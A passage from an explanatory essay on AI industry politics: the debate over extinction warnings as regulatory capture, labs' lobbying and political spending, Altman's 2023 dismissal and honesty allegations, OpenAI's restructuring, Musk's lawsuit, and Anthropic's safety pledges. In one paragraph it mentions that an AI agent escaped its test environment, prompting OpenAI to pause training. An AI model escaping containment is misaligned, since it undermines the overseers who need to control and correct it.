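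The most interesting form of this argument is that once people are debating whether the risk is 10% or 2%, the industry has already chosen the topic. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assumed the people building AI must know best and hardly asked where their claims came from. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Both are right that being good at building a technology doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of the world. But Ball also traces the fear to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to Stephen Hawking. Neither came from the AI industry, which fits poorly with his claim that the industry imposed the story.

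In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. Legislators and newspapers can take up fewer issues than the public can worry about, so warnings of catastrophe may still draw their attention away from immediate harms, though this isn't inevitable. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), takes the existential risks seriously and concludes that managing them means confronting the industry's concentrated power.

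### A barrier to rivals

It is easier to see who would benefit from regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. If all the leading companies slowed together, each could keep its place and spend less to hold it. In most other industries, competitors who made such a deal would risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

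How much rivals would lose depends on the kind of limit. A limit on everyone's rate of progress keeps companies in their current order, which suits the leader. A ceiling on capability lets laggards catch up while the leader waits. But if companies need expensive proof of safety to pass the ceiling, the richest will pass it first. In theory, Altman and Brockman's ceiling therefore favours the leader less than Amodei's limit on speed, provided that smaller companies can afford the proof.

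Amodei's other terms don't fit the capture theory well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. Companies that hope to write their own rules usually want one lenient national standard and protection from lawsuits. An analysis in Lawfare also notes that he has repeatedly insisted regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he had put AI companies, including his own, on his list of dangers, just after authoritarian governments.

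### Scott Alexander's defence

Alexander (2026), a blogger with a large following among rationalists, rejects all three versions as "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be extremely foolish.

His main evidence about outsiders is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Alexander reports that the 2024 edition covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

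The 2023 edition drew on six publication venues instead of two and had about four times as many participants as the year before, though only about 15% of the people invited took part. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a chance above 10%, depending on how the survey worded the question, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. "Over half" was therefore true for only some wordings. The question also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so it doesn't measure how many researchers expect everyone to die.

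The survey shows that serious worry is common among people who own no part of Anthropic and gain little from its publicity. It does not quite show that outsiders are just as concerned, because Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only the next ten years, while the survey's main question set no deadline. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported similar concern in a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

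Alexander is less careful about individuals. He names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, and writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. Yet he has just described Hinton quitting Google, where Hinton had worked for a decade. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is the better example. Of the three, LeCun has the most to sell, since he runs an AI company, and he plays down the danger.

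Hinton's case still helps Alexander in another way, because people who leave a company to speak more freely aren't advertising it. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that many executives tone down their fears when they talk to the press.

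Alexander links to a 62-page record of a discussion dated 27 October 2013 to show that Amodei's concern predates his company. In it, Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debate the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation for research on the dangers of superintelligence. Amodei says he joined the AI field only in 2014 and had begun working on its risks by 2016, so the discussion took place before he had any AI product to sell, and more than seven years before Anthropic existed. The record proves that he was interested in the subject early, but not that he held his present view of the odds.

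Amodei came closer to his recent proposals in a 2017 podcast interview, when he worked at OpenAI. He worried that organisations would race each other and neglect safety, and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley told the *New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept returning to how to raise money and how to win. So Amodei didn't invent the idea of pacing to help sell Anthropic's shares.

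Even so, a sincere belief in 2013 doesn't show why someone voices it in 2026. Amodei had no financial stake in the belief as a young scientist, but it now affects the value of his company, and he may hold it honestly while choosing when and how to express it with investors in mind. Investors looking for enormous returns will also tend to back founders who believe AI will be enormously powerful, and many of those founders will be afraid of it. The warnings can then be sincere and good for business without anybody planning it. Alexander's evidence refutes the idea of a deliberate plot, but Seymour grants good faith and makes a criticism that doesn't depend on a plot.

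### Laws and money

How companies treat laws that might restrain them is a better test. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have made them liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes, including removing penalties for careless practices that had not yet caused harm. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Musk backed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

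California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and demands much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, their own rules for which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. They must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Of these four companies, only Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's. Its lawyers also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that supported SB 53, for his communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was backing critics such as Encode. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers include Google, opposed the bill. Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it.

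New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, and both also asked for federal rules. Both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so neither does much to keep start-ups out of the market.

The companies divided more sharply over federal pre-emption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to override state rules on frontier AI. When the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that spring, lobbyists for Google and Meta pressed the Senate to accept it. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

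Altman's position has moved back and forth. In May 2023 he asked senators for an agency to license the most capable models, a requirement that could protect established firms. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By late 2026 he wanted shared limits. Amodei's position has moved in one direction. Anthropic resisted enforcement before harm in 2024, but nearly everything in his November outline would apply before any harm had occurred.

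Political spending shows the same division. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, tens of millions of them from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman and his wife, Anna. It supports a single national policy in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set aside $65 million for its own groups to spend on state elections. Google had no AI super PAC of its own at the start of 2026 and relied on lobbying and trade associations. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

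Together, Leading the Future's initial commitments and Meta's fund came to more than eight times Anthropic's gift. If the extinction warnings were a scheme to shut out rivals through heavy regulation, most of this money went to the side opposing such regulation. Regulatory capture can also mean winning rules too weak to matter, which describes the campaign for pre-emption much better. The charge then applies more to Meta and Google, which have done less to spread the alarm, than to Anthropic. Anthropic's spending is consistent with its warnings, although a company that sells itself on safety also gains when voters care about safety. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, judges that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

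The mismatch is greatest at OpenAI. Brockman helped pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a state safety law, then a year later signed a proposal to make companies prove their safeguards before going further. He may have changed his mind, and the attack on Hugging Face gave him good reason to. In September, after an agent escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, which OpenAI said came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is stronger evidence of sincerity than any essay. But OpenAI decided for itself when the pause would end, and its November proposal doesn't name anyone who could have made it wait longer.

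## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman and its change of legal structure

OpenAI's founders gave its nonprofit board the power to slow the company down. The board stayed in control when OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, and it owed its duty to OpenAI's mission instead of to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had agreed to leave. Critics tend to conclude that Altman is untrustworthy and that a mission-minded board cannot restrain a company whose staff and investors oppose it. The evidence that Altman is untrustworthy is stronger than the dismissal alone suggests, but the evidence that such a board cannot restrain a company is somewhat weaker.

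### Five days in November

The board had six members in late 2023. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, was its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. In a public statement, they said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily replaced Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

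Altman has said he was going to accept the dismissal until others fought back. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI #16* (2026), because Altman also described setting up a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house that day and spending more than twelve hours a day on calls.

Investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. It refused, and on Sunday night replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take up the offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Employees had money at stake, since investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. But in the letter they also complained,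 correctly, that the board had never backed its accusation with written evidence.

The board gave in late on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo remained, and two new directors soon joined him, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman agreed to an investigation and stayed off the board for the time being.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety, OpenAI's finances or what it had told investors. Altman then rejoined the board.

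OpenAI's leaders treated this as an acquittal, though it wasn't quite one. The directors had said that they could no longer trust what Altman told them, and the lawyers agreed that trust had broken down. His conduct could have given the board a good reason to dismiss him without requiring it to do so. OpenAI never released a full report. Altman told the *New Yorker* he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed orally on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Some directors thought the doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

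### Was it effective altruism?

Many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism for the dismissal. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, and McCauley was on the board of one of the movement's main organisations. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, complained about the directors' "religion". According to the employees' letter, the board had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Reuters reported that the directors had also asked Dario Amodei to take over OpenAI and merge it with his company, Anthropic, which had attracted many effective altruists, but he declined.

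However, Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes. They needed Sutskever and D'Angelo, whom no one has plausibly described as effective altruists, and most of the material against Altman came from Sutskever and Murati. Shear looked into the dismissal and said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors had a legal duty to a charity's purpose, and a charity can stop being useful, so the remark about destroying the company sounds less fanatical from them than it would from a normal corporate board. Effective altruism may explain why Toner and McCauley took that duty so seriously, but it doesn't explain why Sutskever, the chief scientist, compiled pages of complaints about Altman's honesty. Whether those complaints are true doesn't depend on what the directors believed about doing good.

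### The honesty allegations

Toner first gave details in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Taylor replied that OpenAI was disappointed she kept raising the matter, and pointed to the law firm's conclusions. OpenAI has said that Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund. The complaint about ChatGPT is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's staff had expected a minor research release.

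Much more came out in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker*. They interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They drew heavily on about 70 pages of Slack messages that Sutskever gathered for the board and on notes that Amodei kept while at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes many of their findings.

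In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building general AI first, and to help it instead. During negotiations over Microsoft's first investment in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this promise at the top, and Altman agreed to protect it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud and then had another colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

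Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a safety review that Microsoft and OpenAI's rules required. Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning this. McCauley heard about it only because an employee stopped her as she left the meeting.

The board also learned that when Altman became chief executive, he had privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if both of them asked him to. In effect, this gave the two men a power that belonged to the board. All three confirmed the agreement. Brockman said it was informal, that Altman had proposed it over his and Sutskever's objections, and that it was "purely altruistic".

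The allegation with the clearest numbers is that OpenAI gave a safety team far less computing power than it had promised. In July 2023 the company announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* that it got 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said that most of this came from the oldest machines. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati, who told him to drop the matter, saying that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for products.

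The two percentages are shares of different totals. The 20% pledge was based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, to be spent over four years, and OpenAI's total has since grown quickly. If it had quadrupled, 2% of the new total would equal 8% of the old one, still well short of 20%. OpenAI also broke up the team after less than a year. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" replied that the alignment team still exists and is one of the company's largest users of computing power. So OpenAI kept working on alignment, but it broke a specific promise that it had used to recruit and retain researchers.

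### Selling to the highest bidder

Page Hedley's account covers the earliest events. As OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually have worked with an international body resembling NATO, according to the passage that Alexander quotes. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that executives instead became interested in what people inside OpenAI called the "countries plan", under which governments, possibly including Russia's and China's, would have bid against each other for the company's technology.

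Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that Brockman wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would pay for fear that its rivals were paying, even though all would be better off if none did. One junior researcher remembered thinking the plan was insane. Executives discussed it with at least one potential donor, but dropped it after several employees talked of quitting. Hedley had the impression that Altman always gave more weight to losing staff than to the chance of starting a war between great powers.

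Brockman says he never meant the idea seriously. People say outlandish things in brainstorming sessions, and OpenAI never carried out the plan. But Mowshowitz finds the denial hard to reconcile with the documents and several people's recollections of the plan. A conversation with a donor also goes beyond brainstorming. Hedley isn't neutral either, since he later helped organise opposition to OpenAI's restructuring.

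### Is Altman untrustworthy?

Altman denies parts of these accounts and says he can't recall others. In a blog post more than a year after his dismissal, he called it "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #10*). He answered the *New Yorker* profile in a second post in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he had at first dismissed the profile as "incendiary". Kotova reported that in the post he apologised to people he had hurt and expressed regret for his habit of avoiding conflict and his behaviour towards the old board. A habit of avoiding conflict could explain some of the incidents, because someone who tells each person what they want to hear will end up contradicting himself even if he doesn't plan to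 deceive anyone.

Several of Altman's accusers, including Amodei, Sutskever and Murati, now run AI companies that compete with his. But Amodei wrote his notes and Sutskever collected his messages while they still worked for OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley have no rival product to sell. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Murati said in testimony for Musk's lawsuit that Altman had sown distrust among executives and deceived senior leaders, but she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive.

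Farrow and Marantz concede that neither Sutskever's nor Amodei's papers contain a single decisive piece of evidence. Most of the incidents are small, such as offering the same job to two people, and the case depends on their number. Suppose five incidents were each twice as likely if Altman habitually misleads people as if he doesn't. If the five are independent, together they multiply the odds that he does by 32. If all five come from one person with a grudge, they may do little more than double the odds. The actual evidence falls somewhere between these cases, because Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that much of his material had come from Murati, but Amodei's notes describe similar behaviour years earlier.

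The broken computing pledge and the merger provision are stronger evidence, because they depend least on anyone's opinion of Altman. They give people good reason not to rely on his informal assurances, especially about safety. They are weaker support for the view, held by several people who spoke to the *New Yorker*, that he is a sociopath. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman lies a lot, observes that wanting to please everyone and deceiving them often go together in ordinary people. In most chief executives such unreliability would be a management problem, but Altman used to say that running an AI company demanded unusual integrity. When the *New Yorker* asked him about this again, he first said that many businesses could have a huge impact on society, and only later sent a statement agreeing that the job demanded unusual integrity.

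### From charity to public benefit corporation

In 2015 OpenAI was a charity with no shareholders, and its founders said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They announced pledges of $1 billion but collected about $130 million in donations. Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to work there, according to the *New Yorker*.

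The 2018 charter is more cautious than those assurances. In it, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity, and promised to spread the benefits of general AI widely and avoid concentrating power. It also said it expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and investors. OpenAI did not promise in the charter to stay a charity, so its later changes broke the assurances given to recruits more clearly than they broke the charter.

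In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. If someone invested $10 million and the stake grew to $3 billion, they could keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. On paper this fitted the charter's promise of broad benefit well, because a charity would receive any profits above the cap. It fitted the promise to assist a rival less well, because Microsoft could block a merger. Conflicts of interest also grew as employees received stakes in the company. When Microsoft made its largest investment, Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents describing the deal, wrote that OpenAI would effectively hand over control until it had earned enough money. Ten months later, the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, which had no seat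 on the board, but Microsoft's job offer proved more useful to it than a board vote would have been.

Holden Karnofsky, a director at the time and Amodei's brother-in-law, objected to the capped-profit plan because he thought it severely undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, and a lawyer for the board then warned that a dissenting vote might invite an investigation. OpenAI's minutes list him as abstaining. Changing his vote without his consent could amount to falsifying business records, but OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

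In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to change its structure again, under which the nonprofit would keep shares but give up control. Former employees, charities and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, got involved. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion in October 2025, when the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

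The foundation started with 26% of the company and Microsoft with 27%. Later investment has diluted these stakes to about 22.5% and 23.3%, and employees and other investors own the remaining 54.2%. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by mid-2026, the foundation's stake would be worth around $190 billion, which would make the foundation one of the richest charities in the world.

Whether the foundation got a fair deal depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Take a simplified version of the old structure in which investors could keep the first $1 trillion of OpenAI's value and the charity got everything above it. If OpenAI ends up being worth *V* trillion dollars, the charity does better with a fixed 26% whenever

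0.26*V* > *V* − 1, or *V* < 1.35

If OpenAI ends up worth $1 trillion, the charity gets $260 billion under the new structure and nothing under the old one. If OpenAI ends up worth $10 trillion, the charity gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real effect of the conversion, which makes the charity better off if OpenAI is merely very successful and much worse off if superintelligence brings unheard-of wealth, the case the cap was meant for. OpenAI also promised the charity extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would make up some of the loss. Mowshowitz, who considers the conversion one of the largest thefts in history, asks what the charity got in return for uncapping everyone's profits.

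The foundation's powers matter more for safety than its money does. It appoints the company's directors, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, required those directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when making decisions about safety and security, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI calls this the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Meta is an easy comparison, since Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes there, but Anthropic is a harder one because a trust elects most of its directors.

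Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that Hedley helped to organise, still considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public", but accepts that the foundation kept a critical responsibility for safety. According to the campaign's comparison of the final terms with OpenAI's original proposal, the foundation's control is limited because others can also remove directors, although only the foundation can choose them.

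### Could a charity have paid for it?

OpenAI's defence is that it would have had to give up without investors. It said in September 2025 that the conversion would let it "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission", and its lawyers argued in court that it had to keep up with Google DeepMind. The size of its spending commitments supports this defence. OpenAI has made $1.15 trillion in long-term commitments for data centres and other infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware, nearly nine thousand times all the donations it ever raised.

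Some of OpenAI's funding also depended on the conversion. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in early 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment but could halve it if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI has since prepared to sell shares to the public. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had few other sources for the enormous amount of capital it needed.

This shows that a charity couldn't have built the most powerful AI models, but it doesn't show that one needed to. OpenAI could have published research, tested other companies' models or argued for regulation on a much smaller budget. Someone could reply that such an organisation would have had no influence over how the technology turned out, which is the race argument. That may be right, since people do listen to OpenAI because it has the models. But the argument has no natural stopping point, because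 the next model always costs more and each group of investors can ask for better terms than the last. The limit on investors' returns, set at 100 times their money, was generous by any normal standard and lasted only six years.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued the company in a California court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court in August. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring but offered him a quick trial, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*.

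Musk had started with 26 claims, but by April 2026 only four against the OpenAI defendants were still due for trial, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). He dropped the two fraud claims days before the trial. The remaining two were breach of charitable trust, which alleged that Altman and Brockman had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, which alleged that they had made gains they had no right to keep. A further claim accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit as much as $150 billion. He also asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported.

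Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt answered that they were in court because Musk hadn't got his way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk's case was complicated by an email he sent Altman in November 2015, which said it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (*OpenAI Email Archives*). A C corp is an ordinary company, so his suggestion was closer to OpenAI's current structure than to the charity he helped to found. Musk's position was coherent, though harder to explain to a jury than a broken promise. He testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but objected to letting it overshadow the charity and enrich its managers, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported.

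Molo also asked Altman whether he always told the truth, and Altman replied that he was sure there were times in his life when he had not. Toner and McCauley repeated their concerns about his truthfulness, according to UNB. But Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no decisive document or contract had emerged after two weeks of testimony, and described the case as having become a contest over whether to believe Musk or Altman.

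On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide who was right. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk happened before 5 August 2021 on the first claim and before 5 August 2022 on the second, three years and two years before he sued. The lawsuit could be late even though it began more than a year before the conversion it sought to prevent, because the for-profit arm had existed since 2019 and Musk knew about it.

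Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He is right that the jurors answered only questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) confirmed from the verdict form. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI treated its charity properly. But Musk's appeal looks unlikely to succeed. According to DW, the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding and suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely reopen such questions.

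Savitt described the suit as "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and Musk did stand to gain. His company xAI sells a rival to ChatGPT, and he admitted in court that xAI had partly trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. In February 2025, with the lawsuit under way, he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit he accused others of looting. xAI also sued OpenAI separately over trade secrets. Another judge dismissed that case in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported an appeal a month later. Musk's complaint about the charity could still be true, but his interests make him poorly suited to enforce a charity's purpose, a job that American law mostly gives to state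 attorneys general.

### Can a board say no?

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, and nobody could outvote or overrule them. They gave in because the company would otherwise have had hardly any employees. Toner and McCauley later concluded that companies like OpenAI can't be relied on to govern themselves against the pressure of profit. Their experience only partly supports this, because the board also made a serious accusation without supporting it, surprised its most important investor, and chose an interim chief executive who soon wanted Altman back. It might have kept more of the staff if it had published its examples on the first day.

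Even with better preparation, the directors would still have faced Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff. They could keep OpenAI's name and models, but they could not stop 700 people from continuing the same work at a company that no nonprofit controlled. Any board in this industry faces that problem as long as rivals can afford to hire a laboratory's entire staff.

But staff don't always side with management. The countries plan collapsed because employees threatened to leave, the same threat that later brought Altman back. OpenAI was still purely a charity when Hedley worked there, so those employees had no shares to lose, whereas most employees in 2023 did. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a mission is safer when the employees who could quit aren't also waiting to sell their shares.

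The attorneys general had more success than the directors. OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, then dropped the plan while the attorneys general were reviewing it. They could withhold approval without worrying that anyone would resign, and Microsoft could not weaken their position by hiring their staff.

Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, thinks the board's new members are pressing OpenAI harder for returns, and sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in overruling the company they would mostly be overruling themselves. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, does not sit on the company's board. Neither does Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 and has now joined the committee. He can attend the board's meetings but has no vote,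 according to the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain says the new arrangement faced its most significant test in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. The committee might well succeed if it tried to hold back a single model, because that would require far less of OpenAI's staff than the directors asked of them in 2023.

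## Anthropic's safety pledges and its part in the race

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, but by September 2026 their company was winning the AI race, as Karpf pointed out. Critics say it got ahead by giving up one after another of the promises that had set it apart. Its defenders say a careful company can influence the others only if it is in the lead.

Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in the summer of 2026, recalled in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable at all. In Zarkesh's account, it then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to regard pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. This change in strategy broke Anthropic's word only if it conflicted with something the company had promised.

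### What Anthropic published and what people remember

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that safety researchers needed large models, because the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety techniques work only at that scale. The company also acknowledged the risk that "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", and said it must make every effort to avoid this. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, and started releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

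Several people came away from private conversations thinking that Anthropic had promised never to build the best model, although it made no such promise in those passages. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The essayist Gwern Branwen spoke with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would train models at the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, waiting for a competitor to go first. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had also invested in Anthropic, reportedly had the same impression.

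Some people understood Anthropic to have promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and for a while it behaved as they expected. Claude 2, released in 2023, was clearly weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. When critics asked what had happened to the promise, some employees answered that it had never been an explicit commitment, only what the company was generally trying to do at the time.

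Three people with similar memories are harder to dismiss than one, although Branwen told his story only after Moskovitz's had become public. Their accounts don't establish Amodei's exact words. He may have promised something, or described a plan in a way that sounded like a promise. The second would be less serious, but investors and recruits acted on what they thought they had heard, and Anthropic should have told them when the plan changed.

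Anthropic made a different promise, this time in writing, in *Core Views*. It would act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. If alignment did prove that hard, Anthropic would sound the alarm, and in a slightly less hopeless case it might help to halt AI progress while research caught up. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the view that people would have no way to control the technology. That reverses the burden of proof, since the essay required evidence of safety, not of danger. His September 2026 call to slow down fits the promise much better, though it came three and a half years after the essay.

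### The promise to pause

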